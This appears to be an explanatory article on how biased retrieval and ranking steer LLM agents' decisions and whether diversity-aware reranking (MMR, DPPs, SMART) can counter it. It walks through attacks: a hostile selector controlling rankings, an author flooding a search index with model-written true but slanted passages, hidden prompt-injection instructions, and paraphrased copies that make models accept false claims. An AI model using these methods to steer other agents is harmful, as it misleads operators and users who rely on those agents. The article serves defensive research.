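# Can diversity-aware ranking protect AI agents from one-sided inputs?

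## How an agent's inputs are chosen, and who can tilt them

An AI agent is a language model that reads material gathered for it and then makes a choice or takes an action, such as buying a product, paying a bill, or advising a company on policy. A selector, usually a search engine, a recommender system or a memory store, gathers this material by picking a handful of items out of thousands. Because the agent seldom sees the rest, whoever influences the selector can influence the agent's decision, even when every item it reads is true.

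Diversity-aware ranking methods compose a list as a whole instead of scoring its items one at a time. A diversity constraint limits how alike the items in a list may be. Calibration makes the proportions of categories in a list match a chosen target. Exposure fairness spreads attention across items or sources according to some standard of what each deserves, averaged over many rankings. Engineers developed these ideas for human readers, who tire of repeated posts about the same story. The same methods might also stop a selector from giving an agent only one side of a question.

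### One request, from query to decision

Suppose a company asks an agent whether its staff should return to the office, and the agent must recommend one of three policies: five days a week in the office, a structured three-day hybrid arrangement, or remote-first work with optional offices. Usman (2026) gave a range of language models this choice in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*.

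Systems usually handle such a request with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as coupling a frozen language model with outside text that a retriever searches. The model's training data has a cutoff date and never included the company's exit interviews, so the system finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt with the question.

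van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give sample code for the whole route. Before anyone asks anything, a program cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When the request arrives, the agent turns it into search queries, perhaps "return to office productivity" and "remote work staff turnover". A fast retriever fetches a candidate pool, 200 passages in the sample code. A slower, more accurate model reranks the pool, and the system keeps the top k, here 8. Those eight go into the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once, and the agent writes its recommendation from them. Builders tune the first fetch for recall, so as to miss little of value, and the reranker for precision, as Tang and colleagues explain.

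So 192 of the 200 candidates never reach the agent, for practical reasons. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, fetch 20 passages and keep 5. They note that many retrieved articles exceed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that a longer context slows the model, adds distractions and may overflow the input limit.

Many agents now search again with better queries if the first results are poor, but this gives them only limited independence. In the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the agent chooses whether and what to retrieve but doesn't control what is available. Each new query also goes back to the same selector, and an agent that has just read eight arguments for the office may well phrase its next query in their terms. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, lists channels besides search through which outside content enters a decision: tool descriptions,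 tool results, stored memories, installed skills and messages from other agents.

### What the ranking scores measure

To find passages by meaning, a retriever relies on embeddings. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. It does the same with the query, and the retriever ranks passages by cosine similarity:

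similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q · d is the dot product of the query and passage vectors, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and a query about office policy is (3, 4). A passage praising shared offices at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage praising remote work at (5, 12) scores (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) = 0.97. A cafeteria menu at (4, −3) scores 0. The two opposed passages lie on either side of the query but score almost the same, because the formula measures how close a passage is to the query and ignores which side it is on.

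A recommender feed needs no typed query. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual stages: moderation removes forbidden items, a rough filter cuts what may be millions of posts to about 500 candidates, and a formula scores each candidate, mostly by multiplying the probability of each user reaction by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. An angry post about return-to-office orders, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04 for those reactions, scores 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.90. A calm post on the same subject, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01, scores 0.35. If every weight were 1, both posts would score 0.22. Agents already use platforms of this general kind. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) studies ten weeks of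 data from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents only, covering some 175,000 agents.

The formula scores each post independently, so a single story can fill the top of a feed. According to Thorburn and colleagues, this is why platforms often add a reranking step. Instagram's Explore view penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many very similar videos can appear in any stretch of the list.

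Engineers judge rankings mainly by relevance, and two measures are common. The first, Recall@k, is the share of all relevant items that appear in the top k places. If the index holds ten passages relevant to the office question and four of them are in the top five, Recall@5 is 4/10, or 0.4. Researchers also use the name for other quantities, so published figures need careful reading. Wu and Saxena report the share of the five retrieved passages that are relevant, which for the same list would be 4/5, or 0.8. *UniRank* (2026), a study of reranking for mixed text and images, would give the list a 1, because it counts a query as a full success if at least one relevant item is in the top k. Recall also easily reaches its maximum when k is large, according to the survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025).

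NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a ranking puts the best items first. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues give, an item with relevance grade r at position i contributes (2^r − 1) / log₂(i + 1). NDCG@k is the sum of the contributions from the first k positions, divided by the same sum for the best possible order. If a ranker places three passages with grades 2, 1 and 0 in the order 1, 2, 0, they contribute 1, 1.89 and 0, which add up to 2.89. The ideal order would give 3 + 0.63 = 3.63, so NDCG@3 is 2.89 / 3.63, or 0.80.

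Recall and NDCG don't depend on which side a passage takes. Suppose a retriever selects five passages from ten equally relevant ones, of which five favor office work and five favor remote work. All 252 possible selections, including the one made up entirely of pro-office passages, have a Recall@5 of 0.5, the highest possible, and an NDCG@5 of 1.

### One-sided input, false content and hidden instructions

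That all-office list is a one-sided input, meaning a set of individually ordinary items that together over-represent one viewpoint, source or product. The posts that Usman used are typical of such items. One praises the spontaneous collaboration of a shared office, another praises the steadier rhythm of working from home, and nobody would want a filter to block either.

One-sided selection differs from two better-known attacks, false content and prompt injection. False content might be a passage citing a productivity study that never took place, which a fact-checker can in principle catch. A prompt injection might be a hidden instruction in a web page to recommend five office days whatever the agent's other sources say, and a filter can look for commands in text that should contain only information. One-sided selection needs neither false content nor hidden instructions, so a content filter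 has, in Usman's words, "no single malicious string to remove".

Distinguishing the all-office list from a balanced one requires checking the list as a whole. Even a better filter of the same type would still check each passage separately, so its result for a passage would not depend on the rest of the list. Every passage in the all-office list could also appear in a balanced list, so a filter that accepts the balanced lists must accept the all-office list too.

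Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker, WikiCheck, over each sentence of passages that a language model had written to be accurate but slanted, and over ordinary passages for comparison. In both kinds of passage, it lacked the information to judge about 70% of the sentences. Among those it could judge, it supported 73% to 79% in the slanted passages and 63% in the ordinary ones. A filter built on this checker would, if anything, have favoured the slanted passages. The checker is also crude, since it rejected more than a third of the sentences it could judge in ordinary passages. The results show that this kind of sentence-by-sentence checking failed to single out the slanted passages, but they do not establish that those passages were free of error.

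An agent that changes its recommendation after reading relevant evidence is working as it should, and Usman says explicitly that such updating is not in itself an attack. Suppose only 50 studies of office work exist, 40 favour the office, and the agent reads them all. It should lean towards the office. Now suppose 100 studies exist, evenly split, and the selector passes on 40 for the office and 10 against. The agent may read exactly the same text as before, but now it is wrong to treat the sample as representative, and it usually cannot observe how the sample was chosen. It is harder to decide what the sample should represent. It could be the published literature, expert opinion or the strength of the arguments, and an even split is not automatically right.

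### Three sources of tilt

A hostile selector is a manipulator who controls the ranking itself, and might be the platform's owner, an employee, or an intruder. Given a pool of 100 office passages and 100 remote ones, the selector can fill all eight places from one side without writing anything. Usman found that such a change in composition was enough to shift the recommendation of at least one small model.

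Suspicions of this kind are common and hard to settle. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, recounts accusations that Elon Musk used the social network X to increase his own reach and that of accounts close to his views. Conservative users had earlier complained that the previous management restricted their reach. X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), but Leibniz-HBI doubts that publishing part of the code brings clarity, because the role of the company's Grok model in ranking posts remains uncertain.

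A flooding author adds items to the material an agent searches. Wu and Saxena assume this kind of attacker, who can insert passages but cannot alter the retriever, its similarity measure or existing entries. The added passages have to be highly relevant to the question, consistently on one side, and free of obvious warning signs such as false statements. Because k is small, the attacker needs only a few of them. When Wu and Saxena added five slanted passages to a database built from 4,662 Wikipedia pages, an undefended retriever gave them over 90% of the top five places for the targeted question. A property firm could do the same to the company's agent by publishing a batch of well-written articles on the virtues of the office, each aimed at the phrase an agent is likely to search for.

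An agent's inputs can be skewed without anyone manipulating them. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected search results for 20 product categories from the Chinese shopping platforms JD and Taobao, to see what a shopping agent would have to choose from. On the more concentrated platform, one brand took nearly half of the ten products served. Where they could compare the results with the catalogue, the leading brand's share of the results exceeded its share of the products listed. Hou and colleagues treat this concentration as a limitation of retrieval, not an attack, and a popular brand may deserve some of its prominence, but the agent still has a narrower choice. On office policy, a similar skew could arise simply because firms with offices to let write more about the subject than people who work at home.

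### Where a diversity rule has to run

The source of the tilt determines where a defence can go. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that X's published code already includes a diversity rule, which lowers the score of authors who appear repeatedly. But the platform writes and runs that rule and can change its strength at will, so a constraint inside the ranker offers no protection if the platform is the manipulator.

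Against a hostile selector, the diversity rule has to run after the selector, in code that the agent's operator controls, and it needs candidates from more than one side. If the selector returns 200 candidates, 190 for the office and 10 for remote work, the operator can still give remote work four of the eight places. If the selector returns only a finished list of eight, all for the office, reordering won't help, and the operator needs another source that the manipulator does not control.

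When an author floods the pool with documents, the search provider is still honest, so either it or the agent's operator can apply the diversity-aware rule. The provider is often better placed to do so because it can choose from more documents.

When supply is skewed, the provider may be willing to help, but reranking happens only after the search has produced a pool of candidates. A reranker only selects from that pool, so it cannot show a brand or product feature that the pool lacks. To measure this limit, Hou and colleagues built an ideal reranker that always picked the ten products covering the most features. Its picks covered more features than the platform's own top ten, but they soon reached the limit of what the pool contained, with a large part of each category's features still missing. Reranking can therefore correct a skew that arose in the final selection, but correcting one already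 present in the pool requires a different search.

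## How far a one-sided selection moves an agent's decision

Diversity rules are worth having only if one-sided lists change what agents decide. Usman directly tested whether they do in a study first published in June 2026 and heavily revised in October.

### Ten batches of posts, then a choice

In the June experiments, an agent read and reacted to ten batches of five posts and then had to pick one of three options. Usman ran each combination of model, decision and feed 20 times. The baseline feeds contained ordinary posts. In the fully slanted feeds, every post argued for the same option.

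On the office question, Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, recommended remote-first work in all 20 baseline runs, but in only 10 after reading a feed of pro-office posts written by Anthropic's Claude. When Google's Gemma wrote the posts instead, the rate fell to 5%, so the wording of the posts mattered as well as which side they took. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 recommended hybrid work almost regardless of the feed.

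Usman then tried other decisions, some about security. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent chose the option the slanted posts favoured, first with the baseline feed and then with the slanted one.

| Option favoured by the posts | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 4-e4b |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a universal basic income | 5% → 100% | 0% → 95% |
| Remove the approval step before software goes live | 55% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
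| Relax login and access controls | 15% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Adopt a risky third-party component | 0% → 0% | not run |
| Deregulate AI | 90% → 100% | not run |

The same feed design could completely reverse a decision or leave it unchanged. Gemma dropped the approval step in three out of four runs but never relaxed the access controls. Llama relaxed the access controls in every run but never adopted the risky component.

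Usman also varied the dose on the office question, replacing between none and all five of the posts in each batch with slanted ones.

| Slanted posts per batch of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama runs choosing remote-first, out of 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 13 |

In every run that left remote-first, Llama chose the hybrid compromise rather than five days in the office. At the full dose, 13 of 20 runs stayed at remote-first here, compared with 10 of 20 at the same dose in the main experiment. That difference could be chance, since 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Usman places a threshold at around two slanted posts per batch, but the counts are too small to locate one. Even the drop from 20 remote-first runs to 16 could be chance (p is about .11 on Fisher's exact test). The downward trend across all six doses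 is better supported (p = .006).

In June, Usman concluded from these results that slanted posts work only when they push against a model's default and the model doesn't hold that default firmly. For instance, Llama chose remote-first in all 20 runs both with and without pro-remote posts. The October revision withdrew the claim that steering works only against a default. The June evidence for that claim was weak, because a model that already picks an option every time can't pick it more often. Llama's 90% baseline on deregulating AI also left room for an increase in only two runs.

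### The mix of documents and their order

For the revision, Usman compared two slanted selections with each other instead of comparing one with a baseline. The agents now faced six decisions on the same subject: overall work policy, office investment, where to hire, whether attendance should count in performance reviews, who may have an exception, and how to organise teams. Each decision had an office-centred option, a compromise and a remote-centred option. If these options count as 0, 1 and 2, the susceptibility measure is

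Δ = (mean choice after office-side documents) − (mean choice after remote-side documents)

Δ ranges from −2 to 2. It is negative when decisions follow the documents, zero when swapping one side for the other makes no difference on average, and positive when the agent moves away from the side it has read. Suppose an agent chooses the remote option in all 20 runs after reading the remote side, but chooses remote in 10 runs and the compromise in 10 after reading the office side. The means are 2 and 1.5, so Δ is −0.5.

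A slanted ranking can change both which items an agent reads and the order in which it reads them. Usman tested these separately with a matched pool of items. In a susceptible model, changing which items it read produced an effect of −0.68, while reordering identical items produced −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gemma 4 showed no effect in this control, although slanted feeds had moved it on two other decisions in June. For the susceptible model, at least, shuffling the list alone would not have prevented the effect.

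Order matters much more when an agent does its own searching. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents and asked questions such as who directed an invented symposium. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the two supporting documents changed. The agent could take three actions, either searching or opening a document, before it had to answer.

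Putting the wrong document first made agents adopt the wrong answer more often. Xiao and Yu detected this effect in nine of ten models, with increases ranging from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5. When the models received all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten, which agrees with Usman's control.

The agents went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 5 often answered without opening the document that supported the right answer. It adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened that document and in 43% of the runs where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, opened the document in nearly every run but still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time. The agents had little to reason with in these worlds, since the typical document was only 17 or 18 words long and the two sides directly contradicted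 each other. Position may matter less when one source is visibly better than another.

Ranking also affects what agents read during longer searches. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same pool of studies with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. This changed the average direction of the evidence that research agents opened, though the paper did not measure their decisions. A hostile selector that cannot remove the other side's documents can therefore still make a searching agent less likely to read them by ranking them lower.

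### Predicting the shift from five documents

Because susceptibility varies so much, an operator needs to test the particular model and decision. Usman's revision proposes a small test called a counterfactual evidence audit. The operator shows the agent five documents from one side and, in separate runs, five from the other, then computes Δ for each decision. The audit is useful if the Δ from five documents predicts how the agent's decision moves when it reads 45 different documents from one side.

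Usman fixed the procedure in advance, then applied it to three families of open-weight models that were not used to design it: LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus. Testing six decisions per family gave 18 cases, each with an effect from the small audit and a 45-document Δ. The rank correlation between the two was .855, where 1 would mean that both ranked the cases in the same order. The audit's estimate differed from the 45-document Δ by 0.167 on average. At a reviewer's request, Usman also predicted each case from the average effect for that decision, which gave an average error of 0.369.

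In 13 of the 18 cases, the 45 documents produced a Δ of at least 0.2 in either direction. The audit flagged nine of these and raised no false alarms, for a precision of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.692 (9/13). Three of the four misses involved Apertus. On team design, for example, its Δ was −0.05 with five documents and −0.35 with 45. A high audit score is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low score leaves considerable doubt about whether there is one.

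The effect was not always in the expected direction either. After reading office-side documents, Apertus became less inclined to make attendance count in performance reviews (Δ = 0.35). For LFM2.5's decision on office investment, the audit measured an effect of 0.20, while the full set produced −0.30. The audit result still counts as correct because it identified the decision as susceptible, even though the direction was wrong.

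A second experiment tested whether models that are susceptible in a feed are also susceptible when they receive a static set of documents, as in ordinary RAG. Across seven open-weight families, the rank correlation between the two settings was .750 (p = .033). Five of the seven moved further with static documents than with the feed. OLMo 3 moved furthest, by an average of about one full step, such as from remote-first to hybrid. The direct link between the five-document audit and the static setting was less certain (p = .071), and seven models is a small sample for a ranking. All the October results also come from synthetic documents on a single subject, remote work.

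Asking an agent which documents influenced it is a poor substitute for such tests. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with an average of nine web passages each. For 200 of these questions, Llama 3.1-70B was asked to name the passage whose removal would change its decision most. Naphade then removed the passages one at a time and found that the model had named the right one for 26% of the questions.

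### Larger and newer models

The June experiments used small models, and Usman reported then that one frontier model had kept its default under the same attack. The October revision tested three tiers of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) through OpenAI's Codex agent. With 45 one-sided documents, none of the 18 combinations of tier and decision showed a significant effect after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when a study makes many comparisons. Usman does not treat this result as proof that the models are robust.

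With 45 documents, the largest effects were −0.40, for both Sol and Luna on performance reviews, and their uncorrected confidence intervals excluded zero. Five documents moved both models further than 45 did. Averaged over the six decisions, Luna's Δ was about −0.68 with five documents and −0.17 with 45, and Sol's was about −0.33 and −0.08. The slant may be easier to notice when many documents agree, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Since search systems commonly pass an agent only five to ten passages, the five-document result may be closer to everyday use.

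Usman also ran Codex without tools or browsing, whereas Xiao and Yu let two of the same tiers search for themselves. In Xiao and Yu's tests, swapping the first two search results raised adoption of the wrong answer by 33 percentage points for Luna and 45.5 for Sol. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for Luna and 42 for Sol when the user mentioned believing a particular wrong answer and asked for it to be checked. Most of this loss occurred because the searches found documents supporting the right answer less often. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and a keyword search then returned more documents about that name. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

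Older frontier models also changed their positions after long one-sided reading. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models read political works of up to 80,000 words and asked them before and afterwards to support or oppose 51 survey statements on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. In tasks where the choice of a tool implied a political position, the models changed 23.3%, 17.8% and 10.1% of their choices, respectively. These percentages count changes in either direction, so they overstate the net effect of the text, but on balance stated positions did move towards the side the model had read. The shift generally grew as models read more of the conservative works, but with progressive works it usually appeared early or not at all.

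Size by itself seems to help only modestly. Naphade measured how far evidence moved the probability of a "yes" in ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The fitted curve was

average shift = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

On this curve, the decision of a model with 70 times as many parameters moves about a third less. Size accounted for less than half of the variation between models (R² = .472), so it is a poor predictor for any individual model.

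### Repetition and the number of agreeing documents

Eight pro-office passages might present eight separate arguments or one argument in eight wordings. A careful reader would give the second set much less weight. To test whether language models do the same, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

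| Model | Changed its answer: distinct documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Distinct documents changed answers sooner, but paraphrases overtook them as the context filled up and changed more answers in all four models. When a model changed its answer, it did so after 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents on average, or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. The models changed only 10% to 22% of their answers when they read the ordinary mixture of passages that Naphade had collected from both sides.

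The effect could come from the repeated text or from the number of people who appear to agree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested these explanations separately in 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two conflicting tables of facts about a fictional person, place or product, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. With only these two tables, the models generally preferred the government's. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

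Showing the competing source's table twice, under two different users' names, moved preferences by an average of 34 points and made every model prefer that source to the government one. Showing the table twice under the same user's name moved preferences by 30 points. Showing it once with both users named above it moved them by only 6 points. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text, and very little from a second person's support.

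In news, the two usually go together, because many outlets print the same agency report. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim. For the last column, the models also received a note that the three reports were reprints of one agency story and counted as one source.

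| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models accepted a claim much more often when they saw three copies of a report instead of one. Ten copies had less effect than three, partly because phi4 sometimes ran out of space before answering a long prompt, which counted as not accepting the claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the claim from a single report 93% of the time, so repetition could add little. Exact copies had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings. Those rewordings contained no independent reporting, so a manipulator with a language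 model can produce them at almost no cost.

The two studies disagree about whether repetition by a single source sways a model. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three copies to the same outlet, Llama 3.2-3B accepted none of the claims, whereas Schuster and colleagues found that repetition by one user swayed all 13 of their models, including Llama 3.2-3B. The difference in tasks may explain this, since the models in the Schuster study had to choose between two conflicting tables, while those in the Metales study judged a single claim and could reject it.

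Opposing evidence weakens the effect of repetition. When Naphade first gave a model one document from each side, further documents changed far fewer answers. Distinct arguments then had more effect than paraphrases on Llama 3.1-70B, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. A few documents from the other side can therefore have more effect than their number suggests, if the selector includes them.

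### Warning the agent

If the agent knew that its inputs might be slanted, perhaps it could correct for the slant by itself. A warning costs almost nothing and leaves the ranking alone. In June, it seemed to work. Telling Llama 3.2-3B about the ranking raised its remote-first rate from 50% to 85% with the posts written by Claude, and from 5% to 45% with those written by Gemma. The same disclosure did nothing for Gemma 4, which went on choosing the hybrid option in every run. (Usman's balanced feeds brought Llama's rate back further than the warning did.)

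The October revision tested a warning on seven other model families. The warning said that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have deliberately overrepresented one viewpoint, and it instructed the models to "treat prevalence as unrepresentative and assess each claim on its merits". It reduced susceptibility by an average of 0.025, compared with average shifts of about 0.1 to 1.0 across the models. This reduction could easily be due to chance (p = .281). Nearly all of it came from OLMo 3, whose susceptibility fell by 0.175. The changes in the other six models cancelled out, and three of those models became slightly more susceptible. The October test is a better guide to what operators should expect than the June one because it covers more models and decisions.

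Other instructions have had partial success. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added factual but one-sided documents to a search index, which tilted Claude Opus 4.8's open-ended answers to controversial questions. They then told the model that its material might be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on both sides equally. This removed 31% to 44% of the tilt when the added documents argued in favour of a proposal, but only 8% to 10% when they argued against it. Changing the selection of documents worked better in every case. Schuster and colleagues told models to consider the credibility of sources and disregard simple repetition, which weakened the effect of repetition but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. They achieved a larger reduction in bias, of up to 79.2%, by training a small Gemma model to give the same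 answer with and without repetition and combining this with an instruction about credibility.

The clearest success is the note in the last column of the table above. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after reading three copies, but none when the note identified them as reprints of one story. It did almost as well with a plain table listing each report's origin and no instruction. Usman's warning, by contrast, did not identify which documents were overrepresented or what was missing. But somebody has to establish each report's origin before writing such a note, and the benefit depends on the model. The note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. When the three reports were worded differently, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the claims with a similar note, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97%.

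An agent that can search can also look for opposing evidence. After agents had received a wrong suggestion from the user, Xiao and Yu told them to seek evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and by 30 for GLM-5, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened more of the opposing evidence. The opposing documents were always in the collection in these experiments, whereas a hostile selector could leave them out.

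## Penalising near-duplicate passages

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the tilt in Claude Opus 4.8's answers and found that changing the selection of documents worked better than telling the model to weigh both sides. One simple way to change the selection is to penalise near-duplicates. A list packed with one side's material often repeats the same few points, so the penalty frees some places for other passages.

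### Picking passages one at a time

*The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (Carbonell and Goldstein, 1998) introduced the best-known rule of this kind, maximal marginal relevance (MMR). Carbonell and Goldstein had human readers in mind. In a companion paper, *SUMMARIZATION*, they imagine a reporter who searches a newswire archive for airline disasters. The top result and the thirty or so after it are all about the crash of TWA flight 800. All are relevant, but the reporter may well give up before reaching a story about a different crash.

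MMR fills a list one place at a time. At each step it gives every remaining passage d the score

λ × sim(q, d) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between d and any passage already picked)

and picks the passage with the highest score. The operator sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule ranks by relevance alone, and at 0 only difference from the earlier picks counts.

Suppose an agent has room for three passages on the office question and the search has found six. Three are slanted towards the office, with relevance .95, .94 and .93 and a similarity of .9 to one another. The other three are ordinary passages with relevance .85, .80 and .78 and a similarity of .5 to everything else. Relevance alone gives the slanted side all three places. With λ = .5, MMR gives it one:

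| Passage | Relevance | Score for place 1 | Score for place 2 | Score for place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted A | .95 | .475 (picked) | | |
| Slanted B | .94 | .470 | .020 | .020 |
| Slanted C | .93 | .465 | .015 | .015 |
| Ordinary A | .85 | .425 | .175 (picked) | |
| Ordinary B | .80 | .400 | .150 | .150 (picked) |
| Ordinary C | .78 | .390 | .140 | .140 |

Once slanted A is on the list, slanted B scores .5 × .94 − .5 × .9 = .02 and drops behind all three ordinary passages. This result depends heavily on λ. At λ = .9, slanted B scores .756 for second place against .715 for ordinary A, and slanted passages fill all three places again. Slanted B overtakes ordinary A at about λ = .82.

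The slanted side keeps first place at every setting above 0. The first pick has no earlier picks to resemble, so it is always the most relevant passage, and a flooding author writes to win that position.

MMR deals well with outright copies. Goldstein and Carbonell ran it on Reuters articles about Brazil's foreign debt, where two copies of one story ranked eighth and ninth of 20 by relevance. With λ at .7, one copy rose to sixth and the other fell to nineteenth. Such copies swayed the small models that Metales and colleagues tested, so removing the extras should help those models.

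### Scoring a whole set at once

MMR compares each candidate only with its closest match on the list. A determinantal point process (DPP) gives a single score to the set as a whole. Physicists first used DPPs to describe fermions, particles that keep apart from one another. In the form that *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) sets out, one part of the score rises with the quality of the items and the other with their diversity. With relevance as the measure of quality, the score of a set is

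(product of the squared relevances) × (determinant of the similarity table)

The similarity table lists how alike each pair of passages is, with 1s on the diagonal. For two passages with similarity s, the table's determinant is 1 − s², so two identical passages score 0, however relevant they are. Each passage can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its relevance, and a set's score is the squared volume of the box that its arrows span. Near-duplicate passages have arrows that point almost the same way, so they span almost no volume. Dividing a set's score by the total for all possible sets turns it into a probability.

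The six passages above give these scores:

| Set of three | Relevance part | Similarity part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted A, B and C | .690 | .028 | .019 |
| Slanted A and B, ordinary A | .576 | .140 | .081 |
| Slanted A, ordinary A and B | .417 | .500 | .209 |
| Ordinary A, B and C | .281 | .500 | .141 |

The best set is the one MMR found, and it scores about 11 times as high as the all-slanted set. A computer can check every set of three from six passages, but there are about 55 trillion ways to choose eight passages from 200. Gillenwater, Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes*, note that finding the most probable set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Systems therefore usually build the set greedily, at each step adding the passage that raises the score most.

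*SMART-RAG* (Li, Hu and Wan, 2024) builds a selector for RAG on this idea and adds a term for contradiction. A second model estimates the probability C that two passages contradict each other, and SMART multiplies their similarity by exp(−γ(1 − C)), where γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = .8, a similarity of .9 falls to .40 if the passages certainly don't contradict each other, but stays at .9 if they certainly do. Because a DPP penalises similarity, SMART tends to select passages that agree.

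That preference makes sense for factual questions, where one of two contradictory passages must be wrong. On a contested question it works against balance, because SMART favours a pair of pro-office passages over one from each side. The effect may often be weak, though. "Offices help people collaborate" and "home working helps people concentrate" support opposite sides but do not contradict each other, so C should be low.

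Li and colleagues compared several selection methods on five sets of factual questions and claims, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, accuracy was 91.1% with the most relevant sentences, 84.2% with a random choice from the same 30 candidates, and 78.2% with MMR. MMR did worse than the random choice on all five sets. SMART reached 93.5% on FEVER and beat relevance ranking on all five.

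Most of SMART's advantage over MMR came from the weight it gave to relevance. SMART's own setting for this balance was .9 on FEVER. Without the contradiction term, its accuracy was still 92.3%. Removing relevance as well lowered accuracy to 78.4%, almost exactly MMR's level. Diversity therefore need not make answers less accurate, provided that passages are still chosen mainly for relevance. However, Li and colleagues picked the best settings for each set of questions separately, which probably makes SMART look slightly better than it is.

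When a language model reranks passages without being asked for variety, the amount of repetition in its top picks depends on the model. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) gave three models 345 groups of eight news articles, each group about a single topic. They asked the models to rank the articles by relevance and compared the top picks with MMR's. GPT-5-mini's top three were more alike than MMR's, by .044 in cosine similarity. Llama 3.1 8B's top three were about as varied as MMR's, and its top five were slightly more varied than MMR's. The prompt did not ask for variety, so the models might do better with an instruction.

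### A test with true but one-sided passages

Factual questions can show the drawbacks of diversity, but not whether it protects an agent from a slanted selection of passages. Wu and Saxena tested this protection directly, using 452 controversial questions and the Wikipedia database described earlier.

Wu and Saxena simulated an attacker who had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight articles with different viewpoints on a question. The attacker kept the one with the most extreme polarization score, which places a passage on the main axis of disagreement about the question. The model then wrote ten more articles with the same stance, varying the evidence, framing and style. The researchers added one, five or ten of these to the database and repeated the attack in the opposite direction. The database held about ten ordinary passages per question, so ten injected articles roughly matched them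 in number.

A defence then chose five of the 20 candidates for the model to read. Wu and Saxena compared an undefended retriever with three existing methods:

- MMR, with λ = .5.
- SMART, with a multilingual model to detect contradictions.
- BRRA, which adds random noise to the query's embedding to create several altered queries. It searches with the original and the altered versions, then favours passages that appear often and near the top.

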